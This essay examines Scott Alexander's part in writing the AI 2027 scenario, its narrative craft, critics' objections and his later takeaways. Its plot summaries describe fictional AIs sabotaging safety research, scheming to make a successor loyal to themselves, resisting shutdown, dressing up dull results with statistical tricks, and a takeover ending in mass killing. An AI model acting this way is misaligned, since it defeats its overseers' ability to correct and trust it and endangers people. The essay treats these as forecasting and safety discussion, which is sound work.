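# Scott Alexander and the writing of AI 2027: literary craft in AI scenario forecasting

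## What AI 2027 is and what Scott Alexander did for it

AI 2027 is a story about the near future of artificial intelligence, told month by month and meant as a forecast. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it as a website on April 3, 2025, under the names of Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Four of them are forecasters or AI researchers. Alexander, a blogger known for Slate Star Codex and its successor Astral Codex Ten, joined to help turn the group's research into prose that people would want to read.

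Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say their goal in *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy". They published five research supplements with the story. These cover timelines (when AI reaches certain milestones), takeoff (how fast it improves after that), computing power, the goals AI systems might acquire, and the security of AI companies against theft.

### The story

The plot follows OpenBrain, an American company that the authors invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind, and it also has a Chinese competitor, DeepCent. In 2025, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) are expensive and often bungle the job. OpenBrain focuses on models that are good at AI research, so that each one helps to build the next.

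AI 2027 tracks how much AI speeds up research with a number called the progress multiplier. In early 2026 Agent-1 brings it to 1.5, which means that OpenBrain's researchers improve their algorithms as much in one week as they would in a week and a half without AI. Agent-2 brings it to 3 in January 2027. In February Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. OpenBrain then develops Agent-3, a "superhuman coder", and runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. The multiplier still only reaches 4, because writing code is just one part of research and the other parts become the bottleneck. It rises to 10 by June and to about 70 with Agent-4. Forecasters call this an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability that occurs when AI systems speed up the research that improves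 them.

Agent-4's goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to train into it. They are, roughly, to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. The company's researchers get suspicious when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and the copies get better at some safety research, as if the model had been putting effort into sabotage. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times in October 2027. A committee of executives and government officials then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind. At this point, the reader of *AI 2027* picks one of two endings.

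In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues developing its AI. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. Agent-5 becomes a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at essentially every mental task, and most senior officials come to depend on its advice. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs broker a peace under which both countries switch to Consensus-1, a system the two AIs designed together. The peace is a sham because Consensus-1 serves those two AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

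In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain brings in outside safety researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and returns to models that reason in readable English. A new line of models, Safer-1 to Safer-4, reaches superintelligence in April 2028 and does what its overseers want. Those overseers are ten to twenty executives and officials, and the last pages describe a world government plainly under American control, so the ending is hopeful only in comparison with the other one. AI 2027 warns in a note that it would not recommend this path either.

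### A story and a probability

AI 2027 is a scenario, a detailed account of one possible future told as a sequence of events. A probabilistic forecast instead gives the probability of an event, or of each possible date for it. Before the launch, the AI Futures Project conceded that a forecast as specific as its scenario "will inevitably be inaccurate". A forecaster can believe that and still think the scenario is the best single guess available.

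The year in the title depends on the distinction between a forecast's mode, the single most likely date, and its median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 30% later or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, because the chances add up to 45% by the end of 2028 and 60% by the end of 2029. The median is later than the mode because the milestone can be late by decades but early by only a year or two.

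The portion of AI 2027 that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum includes a forecast from one of the authors' models for the arrival of a superhuman coder, with a mode of 2027 and a median of 2028. The authors' personal medians ranged from 2028 to 2030. They set the story in the modal year, and readers have argued about that choice ever since.

### Where it came from

Kokotajlo had done this once before, in an August 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", that narrated the next five years of AI. He meant to keep going until AI overtook people, but he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the episode *AI 2027* that he "chickened out" at 2027. By then, AI in the story had begun to automate its own development, and everything became too uncertain. He deleted the last chapter and published the rest.

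Much of the post proved accurate. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted models that reason step by step in text, $100 million training runs and broad American controls on chip exports. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that "he got it all right" and then listed exceptions: the export controls came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than the post predicted, and the predicted wave of AI propaganda never came. Kokotajlo thought Alexander was overselling the post and said he had gotten a bunch right and a bunch wrong. His assessment is probably the safer one to quote, though he was judging his own work.

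OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post. He worked there on governance and wrote internal reports on how a race to human-level AI might go, but he could not speculate freely in public, and the promised sequel did not appear. He left in 2024. OpenAI told him to sign an agreement not to disparage the company or lose stock options worth millions of dollars, and he refused. After the story reached the national news, OpenAI dropped the condition.

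He then founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. Lifland came from competitive forecasting and ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a tournament run by RAND, the policy research institute. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Dean, a Harvard student, specialized in AI chips, and Jonas Vollmer ran operations. The money came mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor, according to the project.

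### How the team wrote it

The team started with the present day and wrote the period up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and repeated this until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started over ("many times", Kokotajlo and colleagues write in the preface to the print version). This process produced the race ending, and they say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome. They added the slowdown ending afterward, from the same premises, because they also wanted to show a way for things to go better. The two endings therefore don't have equal standing as predictions, though a reader who clicks between them could easily think they do.

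One of two outside inputs that shaped the drafts was a series of about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which participants play out the development of advanced AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, a session lasts four hours, takes 8 to 14 people, and starts in April 2027 of the story, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The team starts there because it regards this as the last point in the scenario that feels close to a robust prediction. Players have included researchers from the big AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. Most sessions end in superintelligence, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. Such exercises are good for finding moves the writers had not thought of, but they are weak evidence of how likely those moves are, because the organizers choose the starting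 position.

More than 100 people critiqued drafts of AI 2027, including dozens of specialists in AI policy and dozens in technical AI work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent estimates for the research on timelines, takeoff and revenue.

### Which came first, the research or the story

Someone who meets a narrative with five technical papers attached will naturally assume that the papers came first and that the plot is their output. It did not happen that way. In an online discussion after publication, Kokotajlo, who had gone over the history with Lifland, explained that the team wrote the story and the supplements in parallel and edited both for months. The influence of the research varied a great deal from one supplement to the next:

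| Supplement | Its part in the story, on Kokotajlo's account |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The team copied its results straight into the story, starting with a first version from early 2024 |
| AI goals | Early versions settled what the AIs in the story ultimately want |
| Security | Partly a check: it confirmed that theft of a model was likely, and it informed details such as the cyberattacks |
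| Takeoff | It guided the choice of milestones and progress multipliers, and otherwise served mostly as a check |
| Timelines | Mostly a check on a date that the team had already set |

The last row has caused the most trouble. Kokotajlo first placed human-level AI in 2027 because that was his median, based on general arguments and a very crude early version of the timelines model. Later modeling and new evidence moved his median to 2028. The team considered moving the whole story a year later but decided against it because it would take a lot of time and change none of the implications. Kokotajlo added that they would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

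Oliver Habryka, whose organization Lightcone Infrastructure built the website, went further in the same discussion and called the timelines model a "semi-random methodology" that had vaguely informed the scenario. Kokotajlo replied that this undersold the model. But one of his co-authors estimated that the model took about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and thought that almost none of the people who reviewed late drafts of the story had looked at the model's write-up.

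The story never rested on the timelines model, so a mistake in the model does not refute the story. For the same reason, the model supports the 2027 date less than a reader might assume from its equations. The date rests mainly on the judgment of a few forecasters, one of whom has a good record.

### What Alexander did

Alexander says that he "was asked to help with the writing" and agreed in large part because Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's agreement. He began in October 2024 as a part-time volunteer. A version of the scenario already existed in what he described to Patel as a "giant, giant spreadsheet", but none of it had been written up.

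On its website, the team says that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean "wrote the content of the scenario and endings", while Alexander "volunteered to rewrite our content in an engaging style". The team credits him with "the fun parts" and themselves with the boring ones. Alexander claimed less in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, where he took no credit for the forecast or for "the lion's share of the writing and publicity". He compared his podcast appearance to that of a concerned Hollywood actor sitting next to an expert on famine.

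Other accounts made him look more important. Patel put Alexander's name ahead of Kokotajlo's in the episode's title and recommended "their" new document to listeners. A New York Times column, which The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), says the group spent nearly a year on its predictions, then adds, "Then, they brought in a writer". The column is right about who did what, but it implies that the predictions were finished before Alexander joined. Alexander dates the project's start to the summer of 2024, so he was there for more than half of it. The team was still adjusting its takeoff model at the last minute, so the forecast kept changing while he rewrote it.

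He kept working with the group after the launch and wrote or co-wrote at least three posts for its blog, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging And AMA*. Late in 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 412*, he told readers that he was not an employee, that "I just rewrite some of their drafts", and that the podcast had probably made him seem more central than he was. The team's next scenario, AI 2040, came out in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. It contains some of his writing, but he is not among its listed authors. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he recalled that he "did a lot of writing for AI 2027" and called the difference between the two projects one of degree.

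Alexander could have done "a lot of writing" and still less than the lion's share, and it is hard to be more precise than that. He may be understating his role, since he said openly that the 2025 disclaimer was for PR reasons, because he considers himself a loose cannon and the team is careful about its image. But the team also credits the content to the other four, even though it had every reason to advertise a famous co-author. AI 2027 is therefore not Alexander's forecast, and it is only partly his story, because he rewrote a substantial share of a text whose events and numbers came mostly from other people. The phrase "the fun parts" is a joke and doesn't identify which passages he wrote. With five authors and at least two full drafts, any of the five could have written a particular good line.

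## How the story holds readers, and the case for strong writers

In early 2025 most people knew AI as a chatbot that could run a web search, while the heads of the biggest AI companies were promising superintelligence within about five years. Alexander said on Patel's podcast that people heard those dates and thought they were crazy. He wanted the scenario to supply the "transitional fossils", a biology term for the remains of intermediate species, which make it easier to believe that land animals descended from fish. In the story, the numbered Agents are the intermediate steps. He also said, in the language of fiction writing, that the five authors had to make what happens feel "earned".

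### The devices

The way AI 2027 divides time into chapters does much to hold readers. The year 2025 gets two chapters, 2026 gets three, and every month of 2027 gets its own. The race ending then covers 2028, 2029 and 2030 in a chapter each. Readers can tell from the chapter titles alone that research is speeding up, because a month in 2027 holds as much of the story as half a year did in 2025. Most chapters open with a single short sentence on what has changed.

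The opening chapter is a good example of how AI 2027 writes for different audiences at once. In the main text, which anyone can follow, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order you a burrito, and people on Twitter swap stories about the tasks the agents have bungled. For readers who might want to check the forecast, Kokotajlo and colleagues predict in a footnote that these agents will score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, compared with 38% for OpenAI's Operator and 70% for a typical skilled person.

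The White House scenes are closer to a thriller. In February 2027 AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities; first place, according to a footnote, always goes to whatever crisis is happening at the time. The August scene is tense even though almost nothing happens in it. The President is worried. Politicians are used to people who flatter them and then betray them, and he wonders if the AIs are doing the same. His questions appear in the narration without quotation marks, a technique called free indirect style, and they end with him asking how this "alignment" thing works, anyway. He has no technical background, but this is the central technical question of the scenario. OpenBrain assures him that its systems are fully obedient. Readers of the April chapter have reason to doubt this, since the company's own researchers could not tell whether Agent-3 had become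 more honest or just better at lying.

AI 2027 centers on one company, OpenBrain, so the reader follows one set of executives and one safety team instead of five or six competing laboratories. This narrative choice is also a disputed forecast. Max Harms, one of the critics Kokotajlo and colleagues answered after the launch, thought they were too quick to assume a single leader instead of a pack of racing competitors. They replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that an intelligence explosion would turn a lead of a few months into a large gap in ability.

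AI 2027 keeps most numbers out of the prose. Kokotajlo told Patel that the team published on a website partly so that it could include gadgets, such as a panel of statistics that updates as the reader scrolls. The panel includes the progress multiplier. Longer technical explanations are in boxes that the reader can open.

AI 2027 also has jokes, most of them small and dry. After Consensus-1 has killed nearly everyone, its robots scan the victims' brains for possible revival. AI 2027 adds in a footnote that arguably only a few people actually died, then repeats the word "Arguably" to end the footnote.

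Alexander had recommended this kind of humor, which he called microhumor, in his 2016 essay *Nonfiction Writing Advice*. He thought it might be what most separates writers people enjoy from writers who are merely proficient. Guzey's *Writing advice* lists the essay's ten headings, and AI 2027 follows most of them. Alexander told writers to divide a text into small chunks, because finishing each one gives the reader a little burst of accomplishment. He also told them to use concrete examples, to defuse counterarguments in advance, and to give ideas strong "concept handles", short names that people can pick up and reuse. AI 2027's "progress multiplier" is a concept handle. Readers who wonder why Congress or the courts don't stop OpenBrain will find the question answered in a footnote. The match is weak evidence that Alexander rewrote much of the text, because a lot of good nonfiction follows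 the same rules and his co-authors could have read the essay too.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Half A Month Of Consolation Writing Advice*, from 2026, Alexander suggests that beginners practice writing without any hedges until they can state plainly that snow is white, and only then return to a normal amount of hedging. AI 2027 has many flat, confident sentences because its authors put the hedges elsewhere. In September 2027, Agent-4 is secretly planning to make its successor loyal to itself. The next paragraph is just "It gets caught." In a footnote to that sentence, the authors say they think it very plausible that such scheming would not be caught. The leaked memo, the committee's vote and the whole slowdown ending depend on the discovery. A reader who skips footnotes will think the discovery follows from the plot, when it was close to a coin toss and the authors had to pick an outcome.

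### Marcus and Morrison on the same devices

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, with help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, gives a much more critical account in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He found the story vivid and fun to read, but he thinks it relies on narrative technique where it should rely on forecasting. Each Agent is more impressive than the last, he says, but the authors never explain how anyone could build it. When the reader might start to ask, the scene moves to Washington, where officials have already seen the new model in a briefing. The language also starts out neutral and becomes more emotional and human as the AIs become more powerful.

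Marcus quotes the opening of the March 2027 chapter, in which OpenBrain builds Agent-3, as evidence that Agent-2 "basically just happens, by magic". But those lines, about data centers full of Agent-2 copies producing training data day and night, describe what Agent-2 does once it exists. The chapter on how OpenBrain trains Agent-2 comes two months earlier and is fairly specific: OpenBrain uses synthetic data (training material generated by AI), constant practice on difficult tasks, and recordings of people working through long jobs. AI 2027 even estimates that the recordings cost $4 billion, assuming 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour for 2,000 hours a year.

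Agent-3 supports Marcus's argument better. It depends on two breakthroughs. The first is "neuralese", which lets a model pass itself much richer information than it could write in words. The second is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model works long and hard on a problem and a new model then learns to produce equally good answers quickly. Marcus compares both to the "positronic brain" of Star Trek. The comparison is unfair for the second, because the AI researcher Paul Christiano had proposed that technique years earlier. Still, the only reason the chapter gives for both arriving in March 2027 is that thousands of copies of Agent-2 are doing the research.

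The takeoff supplement covers what happens next. A footnote in the March chapter summarizes part of it to explain why Agent-3 speeds up algorithmic progress by "only" four times, a figure AI 2027 calls an uncertain best guess. According to the footnote, about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, so a fourfold speedup in algorithms roughly doubles overall progress (the average of four and one is 2.5). For the longer run, the blogger Steve Newman read the supplement as saying that superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research at the human pace, and that AI would speed this up some 250 times and finish in about a year.

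On that reading, the supplement estimates how much research remains and how fast AI could do it, without needing to specify the discoveries. This is a legitimate way to forecast. People have predicted falling prices for solar panels without knowing which manufacturing trick would come next. But readers of the March chapter don't see this argument. They see two named inventions, which seem to explain Agent-3 but are only examples of the kind of discovery that might occur.

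The scenario does seem to be missing a step. Marcus points out that synthetic data has worked best in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, and that nobody knows how to produce it for most other subjects. AI 2027 acknowledges that "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running, is hard to train because feedback is slow and data is scarce. In the next paragraph, OpenBrain trains it by setting a thousand copies of Agent-3 to work on research problems and giving higher scores for more impressive results. But someone has to judge which results are impressive. Human judges would be slow, and a month later in the story Agent-3 is using statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. AI judges would need the same taste that OpenBrain is trying to teach. Progress from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher depends on this skill, but the chapter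 spends only a few lines on the difficulty of training it.

Marcus is wrong about where the move to Washington falls in the story, since the President's briefing comes in May, after a chapter on building Agent-3 and another on trying to align it. But he is right about its effect. When the President's advisers agree that human-level AI is probably imminent, their agreement makes the claim seem more credible, even though they are fictional. Marcus also praises the appendix on superhuman coding as thoughtful, but calls it hidden. Some of the reasoning he asks for therefore exists, but where a reader enjoying the story is unlikely to look.

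### The case for hiring or training writers

Different people have made parts of the argument that forecasting projects need strong writers. It starts from the premise that a forecast nobody reads changes nothing. *Rhetoric for the Good*, an essay from the rationalist forum LessWrong, says that people read only what is exciting, and that "You must be heard before you can turn heads". This is mostly true, though a small audience can be enough if it includes the right people. For example, Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI noticed Kokotajlo's 2021 post before it hired him.

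The premise also assumes that readers will move in the direction the writer wants, and Marcus thinks the opposite is happening. He argues that exciting stories about imminent superintelligence are free marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money on that idea, and that they feed the worst fears of hawks in both the United States and China. If he is right, better prose would do more damage. He doesn't point to any investment or policy that changed because of AI 2027, so the worry is plausible but unproven, though it is serious for a team that wants to slow the race down.

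Another claim is that concrete stories get read and draw specific disagreement. Kokotajlo and colleagues make the point about disagreement on the site's front page, saying that concrete predictions, and public disagreement with them, make it possible to judge years later who was right. Alexander told Patel he hoped people would find the scenario detailed enough to call it totally wrong and write their own.

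The evidence on this point is good. Within weeks, Kokotajlo and colleagues had confirmed two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that there would be no superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against the team's $100 that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than the 2021 post. The writer Yitzi published a rival timeline in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. Azeem Azhar estimated that tariffs could add 15–17% to the cost of an advanced data center, and the team replied that this would cause a delay of a few months at most. Wei Dai found a plot hole: Agent-4 runs the company's network security, yet it lets the committee cut its copies off from their shared memory without a fight. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and said he had considered it before publication but left the story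 as it was.

A survey of expert opinion probably would not have drawn Dai's question. But the team had also asked for bets and offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and this prompted some of the response. Two of the most damaging criticisms came from people who had read beyond the story to the supplements. Newman argued that a single bottleneck anywhere in the research process would prevent the 250-fold speedup. Peter Johnson complained that the timelines model was so insensitive to its starting point that "a sloth with an abacus" would reach human-level AI within a few years. The team said that its model was never meant for such starting points, but agreed that it should make clearer how heavily the results depended on one assumption.

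The third premise is that very few people can both follow the research and write well. Alexander told Patel that good blogging is "undersupplied" and that he finds a new blogger he is really excited about roughly once a year. He suggested that the job might need five separate skills, each of which 20% of people have. If the skills are independent, about one person in 3,000 has all five. This explanation didn't satisfy him, because many people write well in comments and emails but never start a blog. He suspected that they lack courage more than talent. He recalled that a blogging fellowship with a prize of around $100,000 had produced only about three extra bloggers.

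These remarks support the premise less than they seem to, because Alexander was talking about people who can keep up a great blog. He also said that far more people have written good books, and that the magazine Works in Progress gets excellent articles from people who aren't known as bloggers, perhaps because it has good editors. A forecasting project needs one well-edited piece, which is much more like a magazine article than a blog. Alexander qualified the remark in his 2026 advice, saying that about one brilliant writer appears each year but dozens reach the lower bar of being useful to people who already care about the subject. AI 2027 was supposed to reach people who didn't already care, so the lower bar may not be enough.

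Employers' complaints are better evidence. Asterisk, a magazine that covers AI among other things, reported a "serious talent gap around AI communications" when it was raising money for a training program. Several AI policy organizations had asked it to recommend writers, and it usually had no one to suggest. Austin Chen, who gave $10,000 to the program, said that the funding platform Manifund had the same trouble finding people who could write engagingly and also understood the projects it funds. According to its *Expression of interest*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours also wants people who can turn research notes into prose that is interesting, accurate, clear "and maybe even funny", and who know a lot about catastrophic risks from AI. It offers $130,961 to $197,868 a year in the United States for work close to what Alexander did for the AI Futures Project as a volunteer.

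If all this is right, projects should recruit such writers or train them. The AI Futures Project chose to recruit, while Asterisk chose to train, with a plan that follows from Alexander's guess about courage. Before the program began, Alexander told Patel his theory that publishing a post takes less nerve after an editor has told you that your previous one is good. Asterisk looked for people who understood some part of AI well but weren't comfortable writing in public, and budgeted $70,000 for stipends and a contractor to run the program. According to Asterisk's *AI Blogging Fellowship*, the fellows had six weeks, from August 24 to October 6, 2025, to write three posts each, with help from editors, weekly workshops and mentors who included Alexander.

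More than 900 people applied, according to Reletter's *Asterisk AI Fellows*, a directory page for the magazine's newsletter, and the first cohort wrote on subjects from military AI to development economics. Many people want to do this work, but the number of applicants doesn't show whether six weeks is enough to turn them into the writers that policy organizations couldn't find. Alexander has also mentored at Inkhaven, a residential program in Berkeley whose members must publish a post every day or leave. His main advice to new bloggers is also to write daily.

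### Did the prose bring the readers?

AI 2027 is the best example in support of the argument for strong writers. Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the site in the first few weeks and 166,000 views of the interview with Patel. Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Vice President JD Vance said he had read AI 2027. Somebody made a meme of an anime girl dancing in front of the statistics panel, and a San Francisco bar played it at a happy hour.

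But the prose was only one of the project's advantages. Alexander was famous, and by 2026 he was earning more from his blog than from his work as a doctor, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *How To Blog*. He had said at the launch that he hoped his celebrity would get people to listen to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had already made a successful forecast, and his break with OpenAI had been well publicized. Lightcone had built an unusually good website. Any of these could have drawn a large audience even if the prose had been ordinary.

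On the day of the launch, Patel predicted that the scenario would blow up because it was really good, as "Situational Awareness", a long 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had done. Alexander, the professional writer, disagreed that quality would be enough. He said his own blog had grown slowly for years, with perhaps 1% of the readers of each viral post staying on, and that the team was "doing pretty deliberate publicity" for AI 2027, including the interview they were recording. He is probably right, because a strong writer can keep readers only after something has brought them to the work.

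"What 2026 Looks Like" succeeded without Alexander, a special website or a publicity campaign, but it took years to become widely admired, after several of its predictions had come true. A team that wants to influence decisions before 2027 can't wait that long, and good prose is one of the few things that can draw attention to a forecast before anyone knows whether it is right.

The team's second big scenario does little to separate these causes. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which took most of the team's time for a year, describes a world in which the American and Chinese governments act together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement lists Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Dean and two others, but Alexander also wrote some of the text, so the scenario isn't an example of the team's work without him. It is also a recommendation, and the team was already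 well known when it came out, which makes it harder to compare with *AI 2027*.

There is also no visitor count to compare with the earlier million. The announcement drew about 200 likes and 53 comments on the team's blog, but those figures are a poor measure of how many people read the scenario on its own site. One comment does support the claim about concrete stories. The reader was delighted that someone had finally worked out the whole chain of events, then objected at length that an American government this worried about AI would simply take over the companies. To find out how much the prose matters, someone would have to give similar readers two versions of the same forecast, one rewritten by a good writer they had never heard of.

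## What Alexander learned: "My Takeaways From AI 2027"

Alexander was an early reader of the story as well as one of its writers. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) lists the points on which working on the scenario changed his mind. He warns that these are his own opinions, which the rest of the team does not necessarily endorse. He also wrote it because many readers had missed the five supplements, which he thinks turn AI 2027 from a "cool story" into a contribution to debate.

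Many of the takeaways describe what would follow if AI improved as fast as it does in the story. On launch day, Alexander told Patel that he saw "only like 20% chance" of events moving that fast, and that the dates were Kokotajlo's estimate, not his. He defended the dates because he considered them plausible enough to prepare for.

### Superintelligence before the factories

Much of the list depends on the claim that AI could become superintelligent while the world outside the data center stays much the same. Skeptics doubt this because they expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI progress, and construction times and regulation to slow automation. AI would then get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy (including chip factories), and use the new chips to get a little smarter again, over decades. AI 2027 disputes the part about computing power, because better researchers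 can get more out of the same chips.

Alexander's calculation, like the story's footnote on Agent-3, attributes half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. If an ordinary year's progress is 1, each contributes 0.5. If AI researchers then improve algorithms ten times as fast while the supply of computing power stays fixed, algorithms contribute 10 × 0.5 = 5 and computing power contributes nothing, so the year brings five times the usual progress. If computing power kept growing at its usual rate, the total would be 5.5.

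These are speeds, so the effect on the AI itself is much more than fivefold. Suppose that in an ordinary year algorithms become twice as efficient and computing power also doubles, a fourfold gain in all. Five ordinary years would multiply the total by 4⁵, or 1,024. Ten doublings from algorithms alone in one year would give the same gain.

The arithmetic is fine, but the tenfold speedup is an assumption. Researchers find out which algorithms work by running experiments, which require computing power. A data center full of brilliant AI researchers might spend most of its time waiting for results. Patel had some evidence for this view from friends at the AI companies, who told him that the core team making the algorithmic breakthroughs has perhaps 20 to 30 people. He argued that if talent were the main shortage, Google would have moved all its smartest people onto the problem.

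Alexander calls the objection "directionally correct" but thinks intelligence can still speed up research somewhat when computing power is fixed. The same number of researchers could at least think faster. The team also asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers and no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. He thinks these small gains compound and lead to superintelligence in about a year.

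"Somewhat faster" is a weak basis for that. Kokotajlo gave Patel a fuller answer, conceding that extra copies of an AI researcher soon stop helping and that faster thinking eventually stops helping too. After that, progress depends on computing power and research taste. Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed an estimate of how much taste could improve, which the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt made in reply to Newman. Greenblatt guessed that the median employee of an AI company is ten times worse at using computing power than the best one. An AI that exceeded the best employee by twice that gap would then be 10 × 10, or 100, times better than the best. The method is reasonable, but it extrapolates from a guess, and nobody has observed a researcher beyond the human range.

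Alexander doesn't seem fully convinced either. In *My AI Opinions*, a list of his predictions from June 2026, he says that Kokotajlo's early dates depend on a multi-step argument about computing power that he can't "entirely wrap [his] head around". His earlier takeaways had given a clear summary of the team's case on the same subject. A good explainer can make an argument sound more settled than it is in his own mind, and readers of the takeaways had little way to notice.

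He was more open about his doubts on what happens after superintelligence. In AI 2027, the new AIs transform industry in about a year. The closest precedent he describes is Willow Run, the bomber factory Ford built for the US government in the Second World War. Even with almost unlimited money and official support, it took three years to go from the first request to producing a bomber an hour. The team assumes that superintelligence could do something similar three times faster. AIs could easily buy the factories, since OpenAI was already worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined, and the government would remove obstacles because of competition with China.

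Alexander argued this case to Patel with some energy, and Patel guessed ten years instead of one. But in his takeaways Alexander admits that he is skeptical himself, though his only objections are "vague heuristics". Quoting the podcast for his opinion on robots would therefore misrepresent him.

### Hackers, open models and rivals

Alexander expects AI hacking to frighten people before AI-assisted bioweapons do. AI was already improving especially quickly at code, and hackers outnumber would-be terrorists and don't need laboratory supplies. He then expects intense pressure on governments to step in. They would restrict open models, which anyone can download, and be less willing to pause AI development while China might be building an army of automated hackers. But officials might already have some rules in place by the time AI could help someone make a bioweapon.

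The first part of this has held up well. On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations, so they could repair their software before such abilities spread. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One bug, in a system known for its security, was 27 years old. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that on the day of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met bank chiefs to make sure they were protecting themselves.

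The alarm had a basis. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found Mythos about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. It was less clear that it was much better at finding them, because the organizations with access had also started spending far more on looking for them.

Only part of what Alexander expected next has happened. Anthropic announced the restriction as its own decision, though it was in talks with American officials. It also called the model's abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, which is close to the argument against a pause that Alexander had predicted. But fear of hacking has not kept capable open models off the market. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the open model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security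 fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

His argument about open models has a premise that is now out of date. He wrote that the leading companies were a year or two ahead of the best open models, and that an intelligence explosion would also take a year or two. He concluded that when the leaders passed human level, open models would be only somewhat better than the best AI of 2025, and so useless as a check on a superintelligence. Since January 2026, the average gap has been four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, put the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

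The conclusion could hold even if the gap were smaller. Suppose open models are four months behind when an intelligence explosion begins, and their developers keep working at the ordinary pace. A year later, their models will be eight months of ordinary progress beyond where the leaders started, while the leaders will have a superintelligence. But if the open developers can use their own models to speed up research, they might go through the same explosion four months late. The argument then depends on whether they can do that, and on how many of the leading companies' best models remain private.

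Alexander's claim about rival countries has not been tested in this way. He compares superintelligence to a monopoly on nuclear weapons because whoever gets it first can win every conflict and has a reason to use it immediately. If China expected to finish three months behind the United States, it might consider something desperate, such as bombing American data centers. Both countries might also see the danger early enough to make a deal. Kokotajlo made the same comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours, so Alexander probably took it from the team.

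The history Alexander cites is less alarming than the logic. The United States had a nuclear monopoly after 1945, and the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to use it against the Soviet Union, but the government didn't. Alexander says this was because "we weren't psychos", and adds that superintelligence might offer a bloodless way to overthrow a rival, which would be more tempting. That is a fair point, but American restraint after 1945 is still the only real precedent.

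### Ten people on the inside

If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a year, there is no time for a grassroots safety campaign or new laws. Alexander concludes that safety would depend on company insiders, and in particular on how much the leaders care, how skilled the alignment team is, and how loudly the other employees complain. He also thinks companies should keep their AIs reasoning in a form people can read, even if this makes the AIs less capable, so that insiders can see what the AIs are planning.

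This led him to oppose campaigns urging safety-minded people to quit AI companies, and he was tempted to urge them to join instead. He admitted he had not checked the idea with experts. Of his takeaways, this one depends most on how fast AI develops. He estimated an 80% chance that things would go slower than in the story, and in most of those futures outsiders would have longer to act.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Alexander was right that ordinary employees could become a force. But they used their position to ask the American government to back an international effort on tools for slowing automated AI development, which makes sense only if they thought governments still had time to act.

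Alexander also wanted companies to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. He thought this would raise the number of people examining a company's plans from tens to hundreds. OpenAI's "Managing frontier AI risk", from November 2026, introduces safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. This is part of what he wanted, but an internal review doesn't add the outside readers he was counting on.

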